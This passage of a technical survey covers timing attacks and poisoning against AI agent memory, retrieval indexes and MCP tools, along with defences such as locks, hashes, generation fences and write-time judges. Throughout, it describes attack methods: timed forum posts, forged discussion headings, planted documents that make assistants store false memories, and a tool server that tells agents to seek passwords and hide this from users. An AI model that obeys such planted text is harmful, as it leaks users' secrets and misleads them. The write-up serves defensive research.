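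The formula was correct, but the attacker could choose p. The same problem arises whenever an attacker can predict or observe the checks. If the company scans a shared document five times during the evening, an editor who knows about the 02:00 refresh can put in the poisoned version at 01:59 and restore the old one at 02:05, and all five scans would find a clean document.

### Agents that act on an outdated view

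Agents leave a much longer gap between check and use than Unix programs do, because a language model must read each result before deciding on the next step. There is still little research on this. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers on the security of what agents execute and found only two devoted to time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws.

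One is *Mind the Gap*, which introduced a test set called TOCTOU-Bench. It contains 66 office, banking, travel and chat tasks, each needing at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the researchers judged that a later call relied on something an earlier call had read and that could change in between. They tried three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences lowered the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
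- A monitor looked for pairs of tools that form a check followed by a use. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing such a pair into one tool removed the model's thinking time between the two calls.

With all three in place, the share of executed task runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap between the two calls fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

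The drop from 12% to 8% is weak evidence. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, it amounts to about three tasks. The starting rate of 12% is also hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. The shorter gap is more convincing, but Watson's attacks succeeded in gaps thousands of times shorter. Fusing also prevents the model from considering the first result before the second call runs, so it suits a mechanical check, such as whether a calendar slot is still free, but not one that depends on the model's judgement, such as whether an email looks genuine.

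The other paper deals with agents that operate web browsers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw precisely. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent looks at it and s_u its state when the agent acts. Let Bind(a, s) be the button or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

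The page has changed, so the same action now applies to something else. For example, an advertisement might slide over the link that the agent is about to click.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial cases and five real websites, using three kinds of change: a shift in layout, a change in a value such as a price, and the expiry of something such as a one-time password. Every agent failed on at least one kind. Agents that click at screen coordinates failed when the layout shifted. Agents that select a particular page element often coped, because if the element disappeared, the action usually failed instead of landing on something else. A file descriptor is safer than a file name for much the same reason.

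Selecting the right element didn't help when a value changed. In one case, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. It sees a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 while it is thinking. The agent can still select the correct "buy" button, but it should no longer press it because the price is now over the limit.

The defence records changes to the page while the agent plans. Just before the agent acts, the defence checks that record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the window from seconds to around a tenth of a second, although a page that updates constantly could trigger many needless cancellations. The method also requires watching everything the decision relied on, which is feasible for one open page but much harder for a memory whose truth depends on events outside the store.

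### When one answer mixes two versions

The races so far have involved a check and a later use, but a race can also occur within a single retrieval, because a memory service may read from several databases to assemble one answer. Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, measured this in two existing services, Cognee and Hindsight.

In the tested set-up, Cognee stored its memory in three databases and updated it in steps. It staged the new source text, wrote the new search entries and graph facts, withdrew the old chunks, and finally published the official source record. A recall (all the reads behind one answer) could happen between these steps. One answer contained two passages from the same document, one placing Alice in Seattle at Company X and the other placing her in San Francisco at Company Y.

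To measure how often this happens, Qiu and Chen sent Cognee about 20 recalls a second for a minute, in ten runs. In one condition they spaced three updates about 21 seconds apart, and in the other they sent four within 0.3 seconds. They compared ordinary recalls with three protective methods. Each cell below is out of 12,010 scheduled recalls.

| Method | Conflicting answers, spaced updates | Conflicting answers, burst of updates | Recalls turned away, spaced | Recalls turned away, burst |
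|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 199 | 284 | 52 | 0 |
| Reading twice | 126 | 166 | 3,138 | 2,917 |
| Lock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Epoch validation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without protection, 1.7% of recalls conflicted when the updates were spaced and 2.4% when they came in a burst. That is about seven conflicting answers per update. The test was demanding because each run had a single source that kept changing. In a store with 100,000 records, few queries would touch the one being updated.

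Reading twice meant running the whole recall again and delivering the second result. The lower conflict counts in the table are misleading, because the extra work overfilled the queue and the service turned away about a quarter of all recalls. Among the answers it delivered, the conflict rate fell only from 1.7% to 1.4% with spaced updates, and from 2.4% to 1.8% with bursts.

Qiu and Chen clarified the reason with a controlled test in which they paused a recall after it had fetched the old passage and let an update begin. In all 20 trials, both the first and second reads returned conflicting evidence. The update had several stages, and the second read happened during a later one. Comparing the two reads might have revealed the problem, but not if the update had stalled halfway, because both reads could then return the same conflicting evidence.

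Each recall takes a read lock before reading. Several recalls can hold the lock at once, and each keeps it until the service has assembled the full answer, including any results that it would normally load later. An update waits for the current recalls to finish, then runs alone. Any recall that arrives while the update is waiting or running must wait until the update has finished and the service has checked it for errors.

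**Epoch validation** lets reads and updates run at the same time but discards any read that overlaps an update. The service keeps a counter that is even when the store is stable and odd during an update. Suppose a recall reads the counter at 42, collects its whole answer and then reads the counter again. If it is still 42, the service delivers the answer. If an update has begun, the counter is at 43, or 44 if the update has already succeeded. The service then discards the answer, waits for an even number and tries again, making at most eight attempts before the deadline.

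Both methods gave complete and consistent answers to all 24,020 recalls in the two conditions. During bursts, the 95th percentile of recall time (the time within which 95% of recalls finished) averaged 1,475 milliseconds with epoch validation and 1,185 with the lock. Updates, however, were 109 milliseconds faster with epoch validation, because they never had to wait for a recall to finish. The lock is probably better for a service whose users wait for answers. With spaced updates, there was no clear difference in recall time.

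Epoch validation can also discard answers unnecessarily. It discarded 192 answers in these two conditions, and later analysis found nothing wrong with any of them. An update had occurred during each read, but the evidence was still consistent. In the controlled trials, the method discarded 40 answers, all of which were based on conflicting evidence.

Hindsight's problem and its remedy were simpler. It fetched an observation over one database connection and the source text behind it over another, and the text could have changed in between. Qiu and Chen made all the connections read from one snapshot, a fixed view of the database at a single moment. In ten controlled pairs of recalls, conflicts occurred every time without the snapshot and never with it. The snapshot raised the 95th percentile of read time from 19 to 29 milliseconds. Under more natural use, the unprotected version had only one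 conflict in 2,551 recalls.

A snapshot is consistent but may be out of date. If an administrator deletes a poisoned record just after a recall has taken its snapshot, that recall can still return the record.

Failed updates cause longer-lasting problems. Qiu and Chen interrupted some updates after Cognee had written the new entries but before it had withdrawn the old ones, and every unprotected recall then mixed the two versions. They interrupted others after the withdrawal but before Cognee had published the official source record. The answers were then complete and consistent with each other, but they came from the new text while the official record still held the old text. A security check that consulted the official record then would examine text the agent never received. With either the lock or epoch validation in place, the service refused all recalls until a retry repaired the store.

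### Consistent and still poisoned

If an attacker gets a false bank account number for a supplier into the company assistant's memory and the update finishes normally, every database then holds the false number. A lock, a snapshot or an epoch counter would ensure that the assistant receives the false number together with its matching source text. These mechanisms would not detect that the number is false, because they only test whether the pieces belong to the same version.

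They can still make a security check more reliable. If the retrieval-time check examines the assembled answer and the assistant uses exactly that answer, the check has covered everything the model will read from the store. The protection ends when the service delivers the answer. Qiu and Chen note that neither the lock nor epoch validation guarantees that the evidence is still fresh when someone uses it later. The assistant may spend several minutes on a task before making a payment, and the store can change during that time.

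Similar methods can close the gap between a write-time check and the write. A generation fence labels each write with the generation number current when the system authorised it, and rejects the write if that generation has ended. Suppose the assistant's memory manager approves a note from a supplier's email and tries to store it ten seconds later. If an administrator blocks the supplier's account in between, that starts a new generation, and the fence rejects the note.

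Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a memory system with such a fence in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*. The fence held in 199 of 200 repetitions of their test, and they attribute the exception to a writer that was briefly unavailable. It added 1.9 microseconds to a write that typically took about 10 milliseconds. So far it protects only the system's main write path, and the other paths are due to get it gradually. Until they do, an attacker who can use one of them can bypass the fence.

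If a store saves records before checking them, an agent can retrieve a record while its check is still running, unless the store holds unchecked records back. Ding and colleagues propose quarantining new records, and a store can do this with a reading mode that excludes them. Qiu and Chen describe a system, MemTX, that can leave out records still awaiting admission.

### Where the comparison breaks down

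In the Unix attacks, the window lasts from microseconds to a few minutes, and the attacker has to change something within it. A poisoned record planted for the month-end report can lie dormant for weeks without the attacker doing anything more. Shortening the window from seconds to milliseconds helps a browser agent, but that defense has no equivalent here because the attacker doesn't need to act during the wait. The company also couldn't lock the record for weeks, because that would block every update to it.

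The record may also be unchanged at the end of the window. GhostWriter's address was already false when the agent stored it, so if a write-time check passed it, the failure was an error in the check rather than a race condition. Neither a lock nor a version number would correct that error.

Compositional poisoning is closer to a race. In the earlier example of three notes about a supplier's account, the first note's effect changes once the other two arrive, much as "/tmp/X" comes to refer to a different file in Watson's semantic race. Giving each note a version number doesn't solve this problem, just as a shared copy didn't solve Watson's. To catch the attack with version numbers, the store would have to treat the third note's arrival as a change to the first.

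## How can stored content change after it has passed a check?

A document index holds copies, and the publishers still control the originals. In a memory store, the agent's own software rewrites what comes in and may rewrite it again later. In both cases, the model can read text that differs from what the check approved, even if every lock and version counter works.

### Two ways to exploit a copy

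The two standard patterns of content changing after a check come from research on training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies the huge datasets used to train image and language models. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images would cost too much or raise copyright problems. The curator downloads each image once, while building the list, and everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images again, perhaps years later.

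In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes a page after the curator has accepted it, so the curator and the later user get different content from the same address. The easiest way to do this was to buy web domains that their owners had let lapse. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

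Fractions this small are enough to poison a model. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model then misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

Front-running needs only brief control of a page. The attacker posts bad content just before a scheduled snapshot, and the snapshot keeps it even if somebody removes the original minutes later. Carlini and colleagues studied this on Wikipedia, which published snapshots of its English edition twice a month. Each run took nearly a day and copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore estimate when the run would reach article i:

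t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev).

Here t_0 is the start of the current run, and the bracketed term is the time the previous run took to reach the same article. Most of these predictions were accurate to within 30 minutes. If we allow another half hour for uncertainty about the true copying times, the attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the copy, and 32% of reversions took longer than that.

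To end up in a copy of Wikipedia, a malicious edit must be made before the article is copied, but late enough that no one reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues estimated from edit histories that an attacker with the best timing could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They changed nothing on Wikipedia, and they expected rate limits and IP address bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

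To defend against split views, the curator publishes a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. Downloaders then discard any file that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets adopted this defence, but it can discard a lot of data. Of the 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because resizing or recompressing an image also changes its hash.

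The curator can defend against front-running by copying pages in random order, or by holding each copy back while moderators work. On English Wikipedia, lengthening the hold from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%.

The company assistant can also use hashes to detect changed documents, but it should check each new version rather than discard it. An index that dropped every changed document would soon be useless, while a training set can do without a changed image.

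### The Ask Astro audit

*Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, a July 2024 report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes both patterns in a retrieval system. Ask Astro is an open-source chatbot that answers technical questions about the workflow software Apache Airflow. Its index drew on official manuals as well as GitHub discussions, Stack Overflow threads and code submitted by users, and the system treated them all as equally authoritative. Its only filter skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower.

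Trail of Bits' most serious finding about Ask Astro, rated high, was that deletions at the source never reached the index. An attacker who knew the indexing schedule could use several fake accounts to stage a forum discussion just before a run, then delete it straight afterwards. The forum's moderators would find nothing, but the chatbot would keep using the discussion as a source. The system had no feature for removing documents, which Trail of Bits attributed to its being a reference implementation, a model for other developers to build on. Developers who copy the design will therefore have the same gap in their own systems.

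The auditors rated a second finding low, although the attack was cleverer. The indexing job pasted each GitHub discussion into one long text with plain headings for title, author and date. A comment that imitated those headings would look to the model like a separate discussion, under any author's name the attacker chose. A related bug in the step that strips boilerplate let a later commenter make earlier comments disappear from the indexed copy. The indexed conversation could therefore differ from the one people saw on GitHub. A rule to trust statements from the software's makers would also have accepted comments forged in their names.

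Developers had fixed the problem of forged discussions and a separate flaw in the database's client library by the time the audit was published. The audit lists no fix for the missing deletions.

Trail of Bits advises that when a moderator deletes a page, an automated process should promptly delete the indexed copy, and that all other updates should reach the index too. It doesn't consider this enough, because forum moderators may not share the goals of the people who run the chatbot, so it also wants people to keep reviewing the index and log their decisions in each document's history. It also recommends testing every parsing step with simulated attacks.

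### A post that lasts ten minutes

Suppose the company assistant's index includes a public forum about one supplier's products. At 01:55, an attacker posts a thread claiming that the supplier has a new bank account, then confirms it in replies from two other forum accounts.

| Time | Event | Forum moderator | Write-time check | Retrieval-time check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:55 | The thread goes up | Could read it, if anyone is on duty | Has not started | Has not started |
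| 02:00 | The index copies the thread | Could still read it | Can examine the text, the three accounts and the thread's age of five minutes | Has not started |
| 02:05 | The attacker deletes the thread | Has nothing left to read | Has already given its verdict | Has not started |
| 10:00 | An employee asks where to send a payment | Finds an ordinary forum | Does not run again | Can examine the question and the stored passage, and can discover the deletion by following the link back |

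The best evidence about the source is available at write time, but the write-time check runs five minutes before the forum thread is deleted, which is the most suspicious event. A retrieval-time check that revisits the forum would find the thread missing. That is a reason for caution but not proof of poisoning, because honest pages disappear too. A check that reads only the stored passage would miss the deletion.

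If the nightly refresh also removes documents whose originals have gone, the false account number leaves the index at 02:00 the following night. By then it has been there for a full day, during which employees have sent 2,000 queries. But the attacker can repost the thread at 01:55 every night. The thread is then on the forum for only ten minutes a day, less than 1% of the time, while the index always holds a copy.

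If the forum reported each deletion at once, the copy would last only five minutes, so the attacker would leave the thread up. It would then stay until a moderator objected, and a moderator who keeps discussions civil has no particular reason to verify bank details. Synchronising also helps an attacker who edits a trusted page, because it copies the edit into the index. The company still needs to synchronise, because otherwise even a moderator's correct decision would never reach the assistant, but doing so can only make the index as reliable as the forum.

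A holding period works better against this trick. If the indexer waits a day and rechecks the forum before adding new posts, the thread that vanished at 02:05 never enters the index. However, genuine answers would arrive a day late, and an attacker could still succeed by leaving the thread public for a day.

### Text that no filter has read

A memory store can change content before saving it as a record. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave memory systems ten tentative remarks, such as a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Mem0 and LangMem, another memory product, turned all ten into flat statements about Alice's access rights, while a store that kept messages word for word did not.

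The agents that used these memories responded to how confident the wording was. Kwon had five models grant or refuse access requests from Alice, who had only viewer rights. When the memory stated flatly that she was an administrator, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it called this a rumour, four granted none and the fifth granted 40%. Attributing the flat statement to a user made a clear difference to only one model. The scenarios were few and hand-built, so the exact percentages depend on the mix of requests, but the contrast between the two wordings is large.

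A filter on incoming messages could have correctly approved the rumour, which would then have been stored as fact. Keeping the original hedges avoids this, but Kwon calls it hygiene and not a defence against attackers, since they can write a confident lie to begin with.

The gap between the check and the write is even wider when a background process writes memories after the chat and its filter have finished. Summaries add another difficulty because they merge material from many sources. Dash and colleagues found that the instructions for compaction typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted content. In one of their attacks, the planted material repeats a claim, word for word or in paraphrase, so that the summariser treats it as important. The claim reached memory in 45% of attempts on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes, which compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters.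 A filter that reads one message at a time never processes the repetitions together, as the summariser does.

### Checking the message or the record

The company could check the message before extraction or the candidate record afterwards. Gao and colleagues test defences of both kinds.

Rewriting sometimes destroys an attack, which gives some support to checking only the message. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, ran four existing attacks against four memory systems. When they put the planted text straight into the store, a relevant question retrieved it 93.1% of the time on average. After the memory software had rewritten it, the rate was 77.9%. Changing the text to make it easier to retrieve also made the harmful part less likely to survive writing, with the survival rate falling from 59.4%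 to 47.3%.

These losses occurred because the older attacks treated each stage separately. Zang and colleagues then tuned planted text against local copies of the whole process, from writing to use, and it still changed the agent's behaviour in 41 to 66% of cases against the eight defences they tried. Wang and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *MemPoison*, designed an attack to survive selective extraction and rewriting. Its success rate reached 95% in the most favourable setting, so rewriting can't serve as the filter.

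Only a check after extraction covers the words that the model will later read. If the company can run only one content check on its memory, after extraction is the better place for it, provided that the check also receives the original message. Suppose a supplier writes that it may change banks next year, and the candidate record states that it has changed banks. Comparing the two texts can reveal that the message doesn't support the record. The error would be hard to detect from the record alone, which is written in the memory system's own style and omits the uncertainty and perhaps the sender.

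Comparing each record with its source would still miss harm that comes from how the system combines them. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, describe the resulting memory as

M = F(Φ(S, τ)),

where S is the set of experiences that the system keeps, τ is the order in which it processes them, Φ(S, τ) is the history presented to the model, and F is the procedure that turns this history into memory. An attacker can influence S or τ without falsifying anything in S.

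Pan and colleagues tested six language models to see whether genuine experiences could form a harmful memory. In some tests they changed only which experiences the system kept, and in others only the order in which it consolidated them. They counted a failure only if the model had behaved correctly both with no memory and with a normally formed one. Both kinds of change led to bad decisions, although the effect of order depended on the updating procedure. A check can therefore correctly approve every experience and still let a harmful memory form. The researchers set the selection and order themselves, so the tests don't show how often an outsider could control them in a real product.

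### Procedures that revise themselves

Some agents keep editing a record long after storing it. Hermes can refine its saved procedures each time it uses them, and Dash and colleagues warn that this can entrench a planted step. If the procedure runs without an error, the agent treats every step as validated and bases the next revision on those steps. Later steps may then depend on the planted one, which makes it harder to remove.

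In tests on Hermes, 58% of attempts to plant a procedure succeeded, and 62% of the planted procedures influenced a later session. The benchmark measured only the planting and a single follow-up, so the claim that planted procedures become entrenched over many revisions is a prediction based on how the system works.

Repeated revision can damage memories even without an attacker. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without any memory. They then had it record lessons from those puzzles in memory, with the correct solutions supplied. Its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round when it updated the memory after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% even after 50 rounds when it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles in one update.

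The problem also affects stronger models. In a longer test, coding agents could inspect, revise or delete anything in their own memory. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above where it started.

A revision can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. Of the causes that Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify, this one is especially relevant to security. Suppose the company assistant has a procedure for skipping the second approval on invoices under €100 from one long-standing supplier. A reviewer could reasonably approve that. If a later revision shortens it to "skip the second approval on invoices", the assistant has a dangerous procedure that no attacker wrote and no reviewer approved. If each revision had a 1% chance of losing the condition, an invented figure, the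 chance of losing it within 50 revisions would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the raw episodes and consolidating only when there is a reason to, instead of after every interaction. In their puzzle tests, agents given the choice mostly kept the raw episodes and were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate. A checker can also compare the thirtieth version of a procedure against the raw episodes, because they stay fixed.

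### Approved tools that change later

Agents also read descriptions of what their tools do and how to call them, so a changed description can mislead an agent much as a changed document can. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, each of which runs as an MCP server. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave the name "rug pull" to cases where a server alters a description after the user has approved the tool. It recommended that agent software record a hash of the description and check the description against it before each use.

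In July 2025, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025, *CVE-2025-54136*) reported a closely related flaw to the developers of the code editor Cursor. Cursor asked users to approve each MCP entry in a project once, but it tied the approval to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit the shared project could submit a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious one, which Cursor would run without asking again. Since an update two weeks later, even an added space triggers a new request for approval.

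By August 2026, an attacker was trying this kind of delayed change in public. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server that offers to format and summarise text. It counts each client's tool calls, and after the third it starts returning descriptions that tell the agent to look for passwords and keys and hide this from the user. A quick review would find only the harmless version. One account proposed adding the server, or a related file, to other people's software projects 23 times within 74 minutes. None of the proposals had been merged through GitHub's usual mechanism when Fogel reviewed them, so they are evidence of an attempted attack but don't show that it had any victims.

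The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves it to client software to deal with tools that change after approval. Its July changelog (2026) requires servers to state how long a tool list stays fresh and lets clients subscribe to notices of changes. The changelog adds no requirement to ask the user again, and both signals come from the server, which is the party under suspicion. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions in the public MCP registry and could not tell whether any tool's behaviour had changed, because the registry does not keep versions of tool definitions.

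Hashing the tool's definition at approval would expose the change in Deadbugz, but only if the hash covers the part that changed. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined updates that widen the inputs a tool accepts without changing its description, for example by adding a field for an outside web address. A scanner that hashed only descriptions gave no warning. MCP's own TypeScript toolkit made no comparison and sent the widened call.

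Hashing the whole definition catches both kinds of change. For the tool updates that *SchemaCaps* examined, it would have required 2,004 new approvals from users, 807 of them for updates that changed only a description or title. Skipping approval for those 807 would spare users many pointless prompts, but it would also let through a server like the one in Deadbugz, whose attack is in the descriptions.

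## What do write-time checks stop, and what do they miss?

A hash can show that text has changed since somebody approved it, but not whether the approval was sound. That depends on the check made when the text entered the store. In the experiments below, such checks stopped most attacks that put all their harm in one record. More attacks got through when they spread the harm over several records or delayed it. In one benchmark, every detector missed more than half of the planted content that looked like ordinary information.

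### How the checks decide

The simplest checks are pattern rules. They look for wording that attackers tend to use, such as a command to remember something, or features such as an unfamiliar web address. These rules take very little compute, but an attacker can often get around them by rewording the text.

A classifier learns from examples of malicious and harmless text. It scores each new text, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Developers built many of these classifiers to catch prompt injection, so the classifiers respond mainly to text that reads like a command. Other filters flag statistically unusual text, such as text that has little in common with the existing memories.

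A language model can also act as judge. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes three policies of this kind, which form the write-time half of its defence, AM-Sentry. The most lenient asks a model whether the information is likely to be useful later, and the model answers yes or no. In the second policy, the model scores four properties of the candidate from 0 to 1: its expected usefulness u, its reliability r, the trustworthiness of its origin o, and how close its type t is to an instruction. Two fixed formulas then settle the matter:

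U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

The policy stores the record if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction (t = 1) in an email from an untrusted sender (o = 0.2) has V = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. But GhostWriter's false email address could easily pass. Contact information has t = 0.1, so V can't exceed 0.1, regardless of the sender. If the judge considers the address essential, U is at least 0.6, even with a reliability score of zero.

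The strictest policy is more likely to catch the address. The judge fills in a seven-point checklist, and a record that could change the agent's behaviour, for instance by redirecting its mail, fails regardless of its other scores. If a record passes, a second model looks for signs that planted text manipulated the judge. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much*, AM-Sentry sharply reduced GhostWriter's success while preserving the agents' usefulness.

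A consistency check compares the candidate with what the store already holds. Gao and colleagues built one that calculates a risk score for the candidate x against each trusted record m:

risk(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20w)

The check scores a candidate note against each existing record on how much their wording overlaps, whether a detail such as an email address or web domain differs, and whether the note uses wording such as "replace" or "switch". It rejects the note if its highest score is above 0.58. A note that uses such wording to change a supplier's email address scores 0.55 from the last two factors alone, so even a slight overlap with the old record is enough to block it. A note with neither a changed detail nor such wording scores at most 0.45 and always passes.

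This check detects changes, whether or not they are true. It would block a supplier's real change of address as readily as a forged one, and it would miss a false claim about something new because it has nothing to compare the claim with.

### Waiting for independent support

The checks so far return a verdict immediately. Pandey (2026), in *Before It Persists*, describes SAGE-Mem, a system that separates evidence from belief. A first gate decides whether an observation may enter the store as evidence. A second promotes it to belief only if it has enough independent support and nothing conflicts with it. When the agent later retrieves memories, the system uses their provenance to decide which may support the agent's reasoning.

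In a test with long conversations, a baseline that acted only at retrieval let in every poisoned write, and 15.8% of retrievals were contaminated. SAGE-Mem admitted 0.4% of the poisoned writes, and Pandey observed no contaminated retrievals. But under attack, the agent completed only 42% of its legitimate tasks with SAGE-Mem, compared with 66% with the baseline. (The abstract of *Before It Persists* gives 46% and 64%.) RSum, another method in the comparison, also admitted 0.4% of the poisoned writes and completed 41% of tasks, so the results don't clearly show what SAGE-Mem's more elaborate design adds.

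The results were weaker for agents that browse the web. Across five attacks using web text, text in images and image captions, SAGE-Mem let in 25.5% of poisoned writes. A stricter version for browsing reduced this to 3.7%, but attacks still succeeded at retrieval 36.9% of the time, and task completion fell from 19.8% to 9.5%. Perhaps a few stored records were retrieved repeatedly, or unpromoted evidence still reached the model. In a narrower test, one variant cut successful writes from 64.5% to 33.3%, yet success at retrieval rose from 55.2% to 83.0%. A low rate of poisoned writes alone therefore doesn't show that a defence works.

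Independence is also hard to establish. In the earlier example, the attacker used two other forum accounts to confirm a false bank account, so a simple count would give three supporters. Pan and colleagues' benchmark includes pairs of histories that contain the same amount of evidence and differ only in its authenticity, so counting can't tell them apart. A strict rule would also never promote a supplier's real delivery date to belief if it arrived in one email that nobody else confirmed.

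### Documents that tell the assistant what to remember

Judges and classifiers are most likely to catch poisoned content when the attacker has to include an instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, in which a user shares a document containing planted text that tells the assistant to store a false memory about the user. To find a single template that would work with many documents and false memories, they had one language model propose templates and a second explain why those templates failed so that the first could improve them. They chose the final template by its success on assistants not used in the search.

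They then tried it on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory concerned conversation, such as a preference for a brand, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where to upload files. An attack counted as successful only if the stored memory kept the attacker's meaning. In one set-up the assistant chose what to store, and in the other a separate memory manager did. The table shows the percentage of false memories stored.

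| Who writes, and the memory's subject | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, conversation | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Assistant, actions | 97.0 | 91.5 | 6.5 | 67.0 | 81.0 | 88.5 |
| Manager, conversation | 80.4 | 75.0 | 13.6 | 54.2 | 78.8 | 86.4 |
| Manager, actions | 61.5 | 46.5 | 5.5 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |

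When Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed its own memory, it stored 6.5% of the false memories about actions but 64.2% of those about conversation. It was more likely than the other models to refuse explicitly. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's software does. Claude remained comparatively resistant to false memories about actions even in more permissive set-ups.

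The researchers also took 25 attacks that had already succeeded and repeated them on Claude's public web interface with Sonnet 4.6, where 24 worked. This shows that the problem carries over to the real product, but it doesn't mean that 96% of all attempts would succeed, because the test included only attacks that had worked before.

Sonnet was much less resistant to false memories about actions once they were in the store. On related tasks, a memory manager retrieved 94% of these memories for Sonnet, which then acted on 60% of the ones it received. For the other models, the manager retrieved 95 to 98%, and the models acted on 79 to 89% of those. The paper's introduction calls 60 to 89% a retrieval rate, but its tables show it is the usage rate. On unrelated tasks, retrieval fell to 13 to 18% and usage to 6 to 17%.

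Multiplying Sonnet's rates gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%. This is near the bottom of the 3 to 66% range that Pulipaka and colleagues report for the whole attack on related tasks involving actions. For memories about conversation, the range is 41 to 74%.

### A defence that the attacker can study

Pulipaka and colleagues next tried to make the assistants refuse such writes by changing their instructions. They tested a plain rule against forming memories from outside content, a version of that rule refined by automatic search, markers around untrusted text, and the plain rule combined with markers. They also let the attacker adapt by seeing the defended prompt and repeating the search for a template.

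Without a defence, Kimi-K2.6 stored 95% of the false memories about conversation. The refined rule cut this to 6.2%, but the adaptive attack, which took the rule into account, raised it back to 64.6%. The rule therefore prevented 32% of the attacker's successes under the adaptive attack, compared with an apparent 93% under the original one.

Under the same rule, the share of false memories that DeepSeek V4-Pro stored rose from 0.4% to over 20%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either case. With the plain rule and markers, Kimi stored about 3% of the false memories even under the adaptive attack, but DeepSeek stored 56%. A company therefore has to test a prompt defence on the model it will use, and again after switching models.

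Even the adaptive figures are not upper limits. Under the plain rule, Sonnet stored 21% of the false memories in the original attack but only 6.6% in the adaptive one, so the adaptive search evidently missed the best available attack. A more persistent attacker might find it.

A separate model can scan the document and remove the planted passage before the assistant reads it, so this defence doesn't rely on the assistant's own judgement. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 on localisation. That score measures how well it found the passage, not how many false memories would still reach the store.

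The researchers also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity. With as few as 125 training documents, these ranked a randomly chosen poisoned document above a randomly chosen clean one more than 95% of the time. Both methods had a specific target, because the attack depends on text that tells the assistant to store a memory.

### False information without an instruction

An attacker can leave out the instruction to remember something if the agent saves useful-looking information on its own. Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if it contains detectable patterns, such as a command to remember something. Weak-signal attacks look like ordinary facts, records of past tasks or working procedures. Their benchmark contains 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B.

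They tested four defences designed for prompt injection, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detected.

| Detector | Strong-signal attacks | Weak-signal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 |
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8 | 43.3 |
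| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5 | 42.3 |

Retraining more than doubled PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks, but PIGuard still missed over half of them. Adapting PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter large language model, gave no improvement.

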